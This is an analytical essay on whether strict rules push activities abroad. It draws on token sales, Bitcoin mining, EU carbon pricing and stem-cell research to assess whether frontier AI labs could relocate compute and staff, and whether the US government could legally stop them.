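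In a token sale, or initial coin offering, a startup raises money by selling digital tokens to the public over the internet. In July 2017 the SEC published a report on the DAO, an investment fund that ran on blockchain software, and concluded that its tokens were securities. The report made no new law, but its reasoning applied to many other tokens, and enforcement cases followed.

Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, examined whether token sales then shifted to Europe, where EU bodies had issued warnings but no binding rules. They counted the sales launched each month from 2014 to 2021 in eight regions. Their regression controls for permanent differences between regions and for anything that affected every region in the same month, such as the worldwide boom in token sales. Europe averaged 2.6 sales a month before July 2017, and afterwards gained about 14 a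 month relative to the other regions.

Most of that increase reflects the boom in token sales rather than relocation. Europe started with the most sales, so it would have gained the most even if every region had grown at the same rate. It had 43 per cent of the world's token sales before the report (109 of 254) and 50 per cent afterwards (1,008 of 2,022). If European sales had grown only as fast as sales elsewhere, Europe would have had about 760 after July 2017. The extra 250 or so, spread over four and a half years, come to between four and five a month. In an alternative model that compares growth rates instead of counts, Sharma and colleagues found a rise of about 32 per cent relative to other regions, which matches this estimate.

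Even the smaller shift may not be due to the SEC. If sellers had left the United States, North America should have seen a decline, but when Sharma and colleagues ran their main test on North America, they found a small gain. The United States had 101 token sales in the last quarter of 2017, just after the report, the most in any quarter for any country outside China and South Korea. *Ban, Boom, and Echo! Entrepreneurship and Initial Coin Offerings*, by Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, reports that figure but studies a different shock.

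In September 2017, two months after the SEC's report, China and South Korea banned token sales. Bellavitis and colleagues estimated that the bans raised the number of sales in other countries by 83 per cent in the short run, and that the number then fell by 21 per cent a quarter. The increase came mainly from badly rated projects, which may have been hurrying to raise money before their own governments acted.

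A worldwide rush would cancel out in the comparison between regions, but a move by Chinese and Korean sellers to register in Europe would not. Bellavitis and colleagues cannot separate the two events either, because their variable for the bans begins in the same quarter as the SEC's report and may pick up some of the report's effect.

Chance is also hard to rule out. Europe showed the largest change of the eight regions. If the date made no difference and all regions were equally likely to show the largest change, Europe would do so one time in eight. The odds are higher for a region that was already the largest.

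Sharma and colleagues rightly say that they can't establish a cause, although their title suggests otherwise. The report probably led some sellers to choose Europe, but they may often have moved only their legal address. The study located each seller by where it had registered a company, if that was known, so a team in San Francisco with a Swiss company would count as European. About 60 per cent of the estimated gain also disappears when six industry hubs, including Switzerland, Malta and Gibraltar, are excluded. Some of these hubs had offered sellers early guidance or laws written for them.

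Moving abroad did not put a seller beyond American law if it still sold to Americans. National rules also reach the cryptocurrency market through banks and other regulated firms. In *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News*, Auer and Claessens found that prices, trading volumes and numbers of users responded substantially to news about regulation, and that news about bans and securities law had the most negative effect.

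### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to solve puzzles for new coins. The network pays a miner in Kazakhstan on the same terms as one in Sichuan, so a government can't pressure miners by restricting their access to customers. China, then the largest mining country, banned mining in June 2021.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) has the best public estimates of what followed. The table shows each country's share of the world's mining power.

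| Country | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| China | About 0% | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Canada | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| Iran | 3.1% | 0.1% |

Total mining power fell to 57 exahashes a second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses) on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it had recovered to 194, close to its level before the ban, because miners had shipped machines abroad or plugged in new ones.

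Some of the shift in Bitcoin mining away from China would have happened without the ban. The American share had already doubled from 10.6 per cent in January 2021 to 21.8 per cent in June. China's share had been falling significantly for some time before the ban, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*. Trade press reports of the Cambridge figures put it at 75.5 per cent in September 2019 and 46 per cent in April 2021.

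The zero for China is almost certainly wrong. In September 2021 China's estimated share jumped to 22.3 per cent, and nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, the estimates rely on the internet addresses of miners in a few large pools, which together had between 32 and 38 per cent of the world's mining power. Miners can disguise those addresses. The estimates give Germany 3 per cent and Ireland 2 per cent, although the Cambridge researchers know of no significant mining in either country.

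Many Chinese miners therefore probably never left, and hid behind foreign addresses until they felt safe. If so, the August figures overstate how much mining left, and some of the mining that seemed to be in Russia or Iran may have been in China. China still lost a large part of the industry, but perhaps a fifth of the world's mining stayed despite a total ban by a powerful government.

Bitcoin mining has persisted in China despite the 2021 ban. Hashrate Index, a tracking service, put China's share of global mining at 14 per cent at the end of October 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Sales of mining machines are a separate sign that doesn't depend on internet addresses. Spirkovski reports in *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* that Canaan, which makes the machines, earned 30.3 per cent of its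 revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8 per cent in 2022.

Bitcoin miners who left China looked for more than a weak government. Kazakhstan attracted many of them, then suffered repeated power cuts, raised taxes on mining and cracked down on unregistered miners. Russia had cheap energy, but its central bank was lobbying to outlaw mining. The United States gained most, and more than half of its mining was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky, which had cheap electricity and, in some cases, new laws to attract miners.

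The ban may also have made mining worse for the environment. The Cambridge centre cites research suggesting that Bitcoin's environmental footprint grew after miners left China. Strict AI rules carry a similar risk, because a lab that moved to a country with no safety rules could be more dangerous there than at home.

### Manufacturing under the EU's carbon price

Since 2005 the EU has limited the carbon dioxide that more than 12,000 power stations and factories can emit. Each plant has to hand over a permit for every tonne it emits, and companies trade the permits, which puts a price on emissions. In the years that most studies cover, the price applied to making cement or steel in Europe but not to importing it. That makes the scheme a location-based rule, and a better parallel than SOX for a rule on training AI models.

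Economists expected some production to move. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed studies of such schemes around the world. Across 25 studies that simulated a policy instead of measuring its effects, an average of 27 per cent of the emissions cut in one place reappeared elsewhere, with estimates ranging from minus 8 to 90 per cent.

Most studies of what happened afterwards found much less. In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) tested whether Europe imported more goods in the industries most affected by the carbon price, as it should have if the price was driving production abroad. They measured trade in money and in the carbon emitted to make the goods, used four measures of how strict the policy was for each industry, and found no evidence of leakage.

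*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared French manufacturers that needed permits under the EU's emissions trading scheme with similar ones that did not. The regulated companies cut their emissions by 14 per cent in the scheme's first phase (2005 to 2007) and 16 per cent in its second (2008 to 2012), with no detectable loss of output or jobs. They did this by investing in cleaner equipment rather than buying their dirtiest components from abroad. Neither their imports nor the carbon content of those imports increased.

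Companies with plants in several countries can escape regulation most easily, since they can cut production in one country and raise it in another. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) tracked the emissions of such companies by region from 2007 to 2014. Chen and colleagues list it among the studies that found no significant shift out of the EU.

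This is only limited reassurance. The EU gave manufacturers most of their permits free in these years, and the price was usually low, between €8 and €15 for most of the second phase, so they had little to gain by moving. Naegele and Zaklan's result may also depend on their data, because Wang and Kuusi, in *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, used newer figures and found that the scheme had raised the carbon content of EU imports.

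The other reason is new investment. Chen and colleagues pooled four studies of where companies invest and found a significant shift away from regulated places. The shift was stronger in industries that trade a lot and in those less tied to expensive equipment. For the vast majority of German multinationals, though, the carbon price did not increase investment outside the EU, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade*.

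China's regional trial carbon-trading schemes had a clearer effect, pushing investment into other parts of China and abroad even though permits cost only about $5 a tonne on average. Moving to the next province is easy, so even a small cost can be enough. This suggests that strict AI rules are more likely to drive development away if American states adopt them than if the federal government does.

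Existing plants stay where they are, and the carbon price affects only where companies build new ones, if it has any effect. AI labs build data centres much more often than cement companies build kilns, so they choose where to build more often.

An activity can shift to another jurisdiction without any investment. Electricity generation, for example, can shift between states because power lines already connect them. When California and a group of north-eastern states limited emissions from power stations, plants in neighbouring states seem to have generated more. Chen and colleagues found a small but significant increase from coal plants outside the regulated areas, and a larger but very uncertain one from other plants.

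### When does a rule move an activity?

The cases suggest that a strict rule is likely to drive an activity elsewhere when its assets are easy to move, the firm can reach its customers from the new location without falling under the old rule, and the new jurisdiction will tolerate the activity long enough for the firm to recover the cost of moving.

| Case | What had to move | Could the first government still reach the firm through its customers? | What happened |
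|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign listings after SOX | A legal status | Yes, if it wanted American investors | Some small companies chose London; large ones mostly stayed |
| Token sales | A legal address | Yes, if it sold to Americans | Probably a modest shift to Europe |
| Bitcoin mining | Machines | No | A large shift within months, though many miners hid and stayed |
| Manufacturing in the EU | Plants | No, since imports escaped the carbon price | Little production moved; some new investment may have |

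Being easy to move was not enough to make an industry leave a country. Token sales were the easiest activity to move, but the shift was modest, perhaps because sellers that left still needed permission to sell to Americans. Manufacturers could have kept their European customers after moving, but their plants were hard to move. Bitcoin mining used portable machines and needed no customers, and it moved fastest. It also faced the only outright ban among these cases, so it is hard to say how much of the speed was due to the strictness of the rule.

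A frontier lab falls somewhere between these cases. Engineers can copy a finished model anywhere in minutes, but the chips and researchers that produced it are harder to move. The lab's customers are also mostly in rich countries, whose governments can regulate anything sold there, wherever it was made. A lab that uses its best models only in-house would escape that kind of rule, making it more like a Bitcoin miner.

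A lab that moves to a laxer jurisdiction needs the government there to stay tolerant for years, because a data centre takes that long to pay for itself. Kazakhstan went from welcoming cryptocurrency miners to taxing and policing them in well under a year, after they strained its power supply. A government that has welcomed an AI lab could change its mind just as quickly after a blackout or a serious accident.

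## Could a lab take its computing power abroad, and could a government stop it?

Most frontier compute is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate which countries AI chips end up in. By October 2026, 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 had gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China (including chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18 per cent to all other countries.

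*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the EU's share of AI computing power below 5 per cent. All the large AI data centres that companies have publicly reported in Europe seem to have less computing power combined than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic.

American companies also own most of the chips, including many of those abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A lab that rents can leave a data centre when its contract ends, but its next provider will probably be American too.

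Other countries have announced sites of a gigawatt or more, which is about the output of a nuclear power station. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists a total of 5 gigawatts of these projects in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 5 in India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 in Brazil. They may not all be built, and the same forecast projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have only about 11 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade.

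### What ties a data centre to a place

Phillips-Robins and his coauthors built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. They found that a country's advantage as a site depended mostly on how soon the operator could switch the chips on.

| Change to an American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| It opens a year late | $550 million |
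| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| The state withdraws its tax incentives | $338 million |
| It opens three months late | $178 million |
| The US puts a 20 per cent tariff on servers | $172 million |

Chips and other computer equipment make up about 80 per cent of the cost of building a data centre, and they cost much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour save little. Delays are expensive because the site could bring in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity.

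The biggest cause of delay is the electricity grid. In North America, large transformers now take more than two years to arrive on average, and some take five. Companies can avoid the wait by installing their own gas turbines, but those are scarce too. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold out through 2028. The median large project takes roughly 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, though individual sites vary a lot.

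Chips are the other bottleneck. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI chips, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026). By May 2026, chip production was limiting how fast anyone could build, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Financing also makes it hard for companies to move, because lenders often commit money to a particular project before construction starts, and a long delay can make the deal fall apart.

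Small differences in construction speed can change how countries rank in the model. The UAE ranks first and the United States second, but if American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A national rule that delayed construction by a year could therefore send some new data centres abroad.

A safety rule would rarely do that, though. If a regulator delayed a training run, the data centre's owner could still earn money by using the chips to serve customers or renting them to another company. The lab would bear the cost of the delay. The model also covers sites now too small for frontier training, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that its trends are more reliable than its exact figures. The UAE's lead over the United States is only 3.5 per cent of the site's value.

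That lead also doesn't account for the recent war between the United States and Iran. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain, and its military has threatened the data centre that OpenAI is planning in the UAE. In the model, a six-month construction delay and higher building and insurance costs because of the war would put the UAE 1.7 per cent behind the United States. A year's delay and larger cost increases would put it 7.8 per cent behind. A lab that moved to the Gulf for its light regulation would be taking on the risk of further attacks.

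### Moving chips, building abroad and renting

A lab or its landlord could shift compute abroad in three ways, and shipping installed chips is the least attractive. The chips would generate no revenue in transit, and they would need a building with enough power at the destination, which takes about two years to prepare. Bitcoin miners could move their machines because those need little besides electricity. AI companies replace their servers every three to six years anyway, so it would usually be cheaper to leave the old ones in place and send the next order abroad.

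Building the next site abroad is more realistic, and it could quickly change where computing power is located. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, the chips installed today will provide 30 per cent of the total in a year and 9 per cent in two. If half of all new compute went abroad from now on, the American share would fall from 72 per cent to about 52 per cent in two years, even if no existing chips moved. No such shift is happening, but the large American share of existing chips is only a temporary protection.

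Renting is the fastest of the three, and Chinese companies have already done it to get around American chip controls. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, but according to Epoch AI, its rules generally let Chinese customers use chips in data centres elsewhere. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on rented servers there. That November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their latest models in data centres across South-East Asia, and that this had increased since the United States tightened its controls in April.

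This is the best evidence that a lab can train a model in one country and keep its staff and headquarters in another. The lab only has to send the data out and bring the finished model back. This also happened within months of a rule change.

These companies went abroad to get better chips, but an American lab would be leaving the country that has most of them. It would also need far more chips than they did. To rent hundreds of thousands of the newest ones, it would have to find them in the 18 per cent of the world's compute outside the United States and China, at a time when hardly any are idle. Renting abroad could work for a smaller model or for part of a lab's work, but for a full frontier training run, the lab would probably have to commission the site years in advance.

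### New York stops issuing permits

On 14 July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, put a one-year pause on state environmental permits for new data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. She did this to protect the environment and the power grid while the state writes rules, not to make AI safer. The pause still shows what happens to computing power when one government in a large country blocks new data centres.

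The order is narrower than some headlines suggested. It requires the state's environmental regulator to stop reviewing incomplete applications, according to a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, so a company that had already filed a complete application may be able to go ahead. In June the legislature had passed a stricter bill, which would have applied to data centers of 20 megawatts or more (New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026)).

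New York had little to lose from its pause because it had almost no data centres (Izaguirre 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*). Developers were waiting for grid connections for nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres there in May 2026, according to the law firm Linklaters, but many such requests are speculative. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and his coauthors that two-thirds of requests disappear when the developer has to pay something. If that held in New York, the pause affected about 4 gigawatts of serious projects.

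Nobody yet knows where those projects will go, but another American state seems most likely. Developers already look for welcoming states, and those who meet resistance in one can usually find a friendlier one. Carnegie's 24-month estimate for the United States mostly reflects places like Texas. Under China's regional carbon-trading schemes, companies likewise moved activity to less strict regions within the country.

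Developers could run out of friendly states if enough states copied New York's ban. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, which have welcomed data centres, have proposed bills to block new ones. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants data centres to cover all their own costs and to build only on previously developed land. But in early December New York still had the only statewide ban.

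Dacombe (2026), in *America's AI backlash won't help Britain*, thinks a wider American slowdown wouldn't send the work to Britain. Some states may overregulate, but she puts the chance that all 50 become less competitive than Britain at close to zero. The Carnegie model supports her even for a nationwide slowdown. With a year's delay in every state, the United States would still rank ahead of Britain, where the typical project already takes ten months longer. The countries that would gain are the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, which Dacombe's argument doesn't rule out.

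### Could Washington forbid a lab to leave?

A lab may face a legal obstacle as well as these practical ones. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the president could use his existing powers to stop a leading lab from leaving, and probably would.

The essay's scenario involves a lab that wants to escape the American government's reach entirely, perhaps because of a strict safety law or a political feud. If the lab kept renting computing power from Amazon or Microsoft, the government could still put pressure on it through those companies. The lab would therefore have to take its chips, staff, money and technology abroad, and the president could block most of that.

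The first power is export control, which lets the Commerce Department decide which goods need a licence to leave the country. AI chips are on its list of controlled goods. Shipping a controlled chip abroad counts as an export even if the company is sending it to itself. The president can tighten the list without asking Congress.

The second is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions. If the president declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Those would include buying land in Canada for a data centre or selling the company to a foreign parent. People who break either law can be sent to prison.

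A lab's staff could try to leave without its assets and start a new company abroad. Redwood Research concedes that the government probably couldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own savings. But it could press chipmakers, which depend on American software and equipment, to refuse to supply the new company. Banks that do business in the United States, including almost every large bank in the world, would also have to turn the company away, so it would struggle even to pay salaries. Unless it started far ahead of everyone else, it would fall behind the labs that stayed.

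A lab also could not move abroad in secret, because hundreds of staff would have to know about the plan. It would need millions of chips, while smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That is a serious gap in American export controls and about a third of China's compute, but it is roughly 4 per cent of the compute that Stanford counts worldwide, and it took many smugglers several years.

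Redwood concludes that American labs can't use the threat of relocation to bargain with Washington. That conclusion is right for a sudden and complete departure, but less certain for a lab that only wants to escape one rule, since it could do that without leaving the government's reach.

### How firm is the legal argument?

The U.S. government's case for blocking a move is strongest for chips. Export rules apply to goods that leave the country, whoever owns them, and courts rarely question them. The rules on chips have been strictest for China and other rivals, so the president might need a new order to stop a move to Canada, but he could issue one quickly. Most labs rent their chips, so the order would mainly bind cloud companies, which have far more to lose in the United States than any one lab's business is worth.

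IEEPA is a little less certain. The act applies only to threats that come mostly from outside the country, and a lab's lawyers would argue that an American company moving to Toronto is not a foreign threat. Redwood expects courts to accept that frontier AI beyond American control would be one. They probably would, because judges usually defer to presidents on emergencies. Courts ruled against the tariffs Donald Trump imposed under the act, but Redwood replies that those were taxes, whereas stopping a lab from leaving would take a ban on transactions, which the act plainly allows.

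The weakest part of the argument is the claim that moving a lab's technology would be illegal. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are easy to copy and hard to classify legally. IEEPA does not let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked President Trump's orders against TikTok in 2020. It is unclear whether the exception would protect a frontier model's weights. The Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped that rule a few months later.

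Washington has since shown that it will act anyway. In June 2026 it issued a directive placing export controls on Mythos and Fable, AI models made by Anthropic, an American company that wasn't trying to leave. It is hard to believe that the same government would let Anthropic move to Switzerland.

### What if the president dislikes the rule?

Redwood's argument depends on the president wanting to use these powers, since no law obliges him to. A president who supports a strict safety rule would have good reason to use them to stop labs from escaping it, but one who opposes the rule, perhaps because Congress or an earlier president made it, might not.

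Such a president would still be unlikely to let a frontier lab leave. The AI Action Plan of 2025 calls American dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and both parties broadly agree. He could more easily help the lab by enforcing the rule weakly or asking Congress to repeal it, and then the lab would have no reason to go. The greater danger for the rule's supporters is a compromise in which the lab keeps its headquarters in San Francisco and the president approves chips for a training site in a friendly country. He could present that as spreading American technology.

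Moving computing power abroad is already close to official US policy, though for other reasons. The Trump administration has been fairly relaxed about chip exports, and OpenAI's planned site in the UAE would give an American lab control of American chips there. Redwood Research answers that chip exports are different, because the profits stay in the United States and the government can cut off supply later. That is a good reason to expect Washington to stop a lab from emigrating, but no reason to expect it to stop a lab from training abroad, since the United States would still keep the profits and control over supply.

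The main gap in the argument is therefore a gradual shift. A lab could put one new site in Finland, the next in the UAE and its largest training runs in both, without any single move that amounted to leaving. Redwood expects a backlash against this too, and cites a Biden-era rule that required companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, but the government has since rescinded that rule. Until something replaces it, a lab could escape a rule that covered only training in the United States without testing the president's powers. Lawmakers could prevent this by making the rule cover an American lab's training wherever it took place.

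This argument applies only to American labs. Mistral, founded by former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind, is already based in France, so the US government has no move abroad to block. It could still deny Mistral chips, but punishing an ally's company merely for operating would be a much bigger step than stopping an American lab from leaving.

States can't use any of these powers. California can't license exports to Texas or freeze a lab's bank account because the lab is moving to Austin. If California passes a strict rule, only practical ties keep a lab there, and a president who dislikes the rule may welcome the lab's departure.

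### Manus and the limits of moving to Singapore

China has already had to decide whether to let an AI company leave. Manus was not a frontier lab, since its main product was an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or writing code on its own. But it moved its headquarters and most of its staff to another country and then sold itself to a foreign company, as a lab fleeing a government might do.

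Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, set up the company behind it in Beijing in 2022, and a Singapore company followed around 2023. Manus launched in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. John Cornyn, a Republican senator, attacked Benchmark for funding a Chinese rival. In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. It's not clear how much the move was meant to escape Beijing and how much it was meant to make Manus look less Chinese to Americans.

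On 29 December 2025 Manus, formally a Singaporean company, announced that it was joining the American company Meta, for a price the press put at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. A Meta spokesperson said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China (Fortune (2025)).

Beijing did not accept this, and in January its commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale had broken rules on exports, technology transfer and foreign investment. In March officials called Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). In a one-line statement on 27 April, the government prohibited the acquisition and ordered the companies to undo it, without giving reasons.

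According to a legal analysis published by Chambers, a directory of lawyers, Beijing could claim authority over a deal between two foreign companies because Chinese law lets the government review foreign investment in China, including indirect investment, on national security grounds. The order referred to the "Manus project" instead of the shares of the Singapore company. That wording suggests that officials looked at the product, the technology and the people, which had all started in China, and treated the new address as irrelevant. The parties could not appeal. It remains unclear how much connection with China is enough for this treatment, and that uncertainty may discourage other companies from trying the same thing.

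Undoing the deal took months, because Meta had already paid and had absorbed Manus's staff. In August some of Manus's former investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, bought it back for $2 billion (Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026)). Benchmark did not take part, and Tencent took over Benchmark's old stake and became the largest shareholder. Manus said it would delete data that some users had generated since the sale to Meta (AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026)). By September it was operating independently under its original founders.

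Beijing therefore reversed the sale, but it had not stopped the move. The team had been in Singapore for several months before officials intervened, and they did so because of the prospect of an American giant owning the product. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, said the order was not a ban on AI companies going abroad. But at about the same time, Chinese agencies told the AI companies Moonshot and StepFun to refuse American investment unless they had clearance, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz.

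The US government would find some of this harder to copy. An American president can't normally stop citizens from leaving the country because he dislikes a business deal, and a lab could challenge his orders in court. But he would have advantages that Beijing lacked, because an American lab abroad would probably need American chips or banks, while Manus didn't need Chinese ones to survive in Singapore.

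The case also shows that a government can act long after a company has moved. An American lab that settled in another country would have to convince its lenders and any future buyer that the US government would not act against it later. Because of that risk, lenders would probably charge more and a buyer would probably offer less.

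## Would researchers and investors follow a lab abroad?

Manus's move to Singapore shows that an AI company can relocate its people, but Manus was a startup barely three years old. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in mid-2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). A lab of that size would have to persuade thousands of people to emigrate, and its investors would have to keep paying for its chips.

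### Where the researchers are

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses data from the company Zeki to count leading AI authors and inventors in 21 countries. In 2025 the United States had 42 per cent of them. The data exclude China, which publishes more AI research than any other country, so the true American share is lower.

| Country | Leading AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Arrivals minus departures, monthly average |
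|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +26.0 |
| India | 50,460 | −16.9 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +5.2 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −7.1 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | −2.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | +3.1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | +2.6 |

The American gain peaked at about 325 people a month in 2022 and had fallen 92 per cent by 2025. Some of the fall may be a delay in the data, because researchers who move may not publish from their new address for a while. Researchers have become less likely to come to the United States, but no other country listed gained more than about five people a month, so they have not started gathering anywhere else.

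Many AI researchers in the United States are immigrants. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37 per cent in the United States. Immigrants have already moved country once, so some might do it again, but those waiting for permanent residence could lose their place in the queue by leaving.

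American visa policy has become less welcoming since 2025. In September 2025, the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for certain applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026, and the government cannot collect it during its appeal, according to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The government has also proposed a separate $103,265 fee, which would be added to the first if both survive.

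Some technology workers have already left the United States. *H-1B Visa Workers are Fed Up and Abandoning American Tech Jobs* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that fees and delays are pushing out staff at companies such as Google and IBM. The Star's *Trump’s H-1B crackdown is starting to drive tech talent back to India* (2026) describes a man who returned to India in May with his wife and two children after 15 years in the United States. These articles cover technology workers in general and don't show how many frontier researchers have gone. They also describe people who left their employers, whereas a lab moving abroad would ask its staff to move with it.

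### What holds a cluster together

A researcher in San Francisco can leave OpenAI for Anthropic without moving house, and California does not enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. If a lab asked its staff to move to Abu Dhabi, its rivals could offer them similar work in San Francisco. A researcher who moved to Abu Dhabi and then fell out with the lab might have to change country again.

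Families make moving harder still. Many researchers have partners with careers of their own, often in the same industry, and a city with one frontier lab may have no suitable job for the partner. A lab can pay moving costs, but it can't easily replace a partner's job. Researchers may also have children who are settled in school.

Labs also pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years, and employees who leave lose any unvested shares. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of share-based pay in the first half of 2026, or about $415,000 per employee. This kind of pay ties staff to the company rather than to Silicon Valley. If the whole lab moved, an engineer who refused to go could lose the unvested shares, which would help the lab take its staff with it. The incentive to follow would weaken after a stock market listing, when employees could sell the shares they already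 owned and more of them could afford to refuse.

Some staff might also object to the reason for the move. The technology newsletter Newcomer argues that Anthropic's support for regulation has helped it recruit and keep the best AI researchers. That is one commentator's opinion, but a lab that moved abroad to escape a safety rule would probably lose some of the people who joined because it took safety seriously.

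### How many people would have to go?

A lab might not need to move thousands of people. A few dozen researchers may hold the decisive know-how for training a frontier model, such as which experiments failed and why, and they could take it anywhere. Companies behave as though this is true. OpenAI opened a Zurich office in late 2024 with three researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind, and Meta hired all three about six months later.

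Labs could also send people to London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices. An American employee who moved there would have colleagues on arrival and other AI employers in the same city, so some of the objections to Abu Dhabi would not apply.

AI could further reduce the number of people a lab would need to relocate. Anthropic told investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If a hundred people with enough AI agents could do the work of a thousand, a lab would need to persuade only a hundred families to move.

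So far, though, automation hasn't shrunk Anthropic's staff. Its revenue per employee rose about 371 per cent in a year, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, but its total revenue rose roughly fourteen-fold, so its staff must have more than doubled. Replacing researchers with AI agents would also make a lab more dependent on chips, which are harder to move than people.

### Stem-cell scientists after 2001

The best-measured case of a research restriction that might have driven scientists abroad is President George W. Bush's August 2001 limit on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. The money could support work only on cell lines (stocks of cells that keep dividing) that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money, but most academic biologists depended on federal grants. Other countries, including Britain, were more permissive.

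Supporters of stem cell research warned of a brain drain, and BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* called this one of their most persuasive arguments. A famous example was Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco, who left for Britain. But he decided to go before Bush announced the policy, and blamed political uncertainty.

Aaron Levine, then at Princeton, tested the claim by asking American stem-cell scientists about job offers and comparing their answers with those of biomedical scientists in less contentious fields. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes his finding that the stem-cell scientists were significantly more likely to have received an offer in the previous 12 months. Capitol Weekly reported that they were 1.6 times as likely to have had any offer and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad.

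These ratios may reflect small absolute differences. For example, if 1% of other biomedical scientists had a foreign offer, about 5% of stem-cell scientists did. A fashionable new field would attract offers under any funding rules, and not everyone who gets an offer moves. Levine expected the largest movement to be within the United States, towards California, where voters had approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004.

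Policy affected where stem cell scientists wanted to work, though lax rules didn't make every country attractive. *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* found that permissive state policies strongly predicted which states scientists preferred, at least in the field's early years. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive national policies also predicted which countries they preferred, although China appealed mainly to American scientists of Chinese origin.

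American stem-cell research did suffer under the policy. *An international gap in human ES cell research* (2006) reported a gap between American and foreign publications, but publication counts can't be used to tell whether anyone had moved. Furman, Murray and Stern used citations to track who was building on important stem-cell discoveries, and compared American with foreign scientists before and after the policy. They estimated that American output fell 35 to 40 per cent below what it would have been without the policy.

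The gap then narrowed. Furman and his coauthors found no long-term decline in papers by scientists who published in elite journals, or in papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues. Much of the adjustment therefore seems to have happened without emigration, as leading scientists found other funding or worked with people in countries without the restriction.

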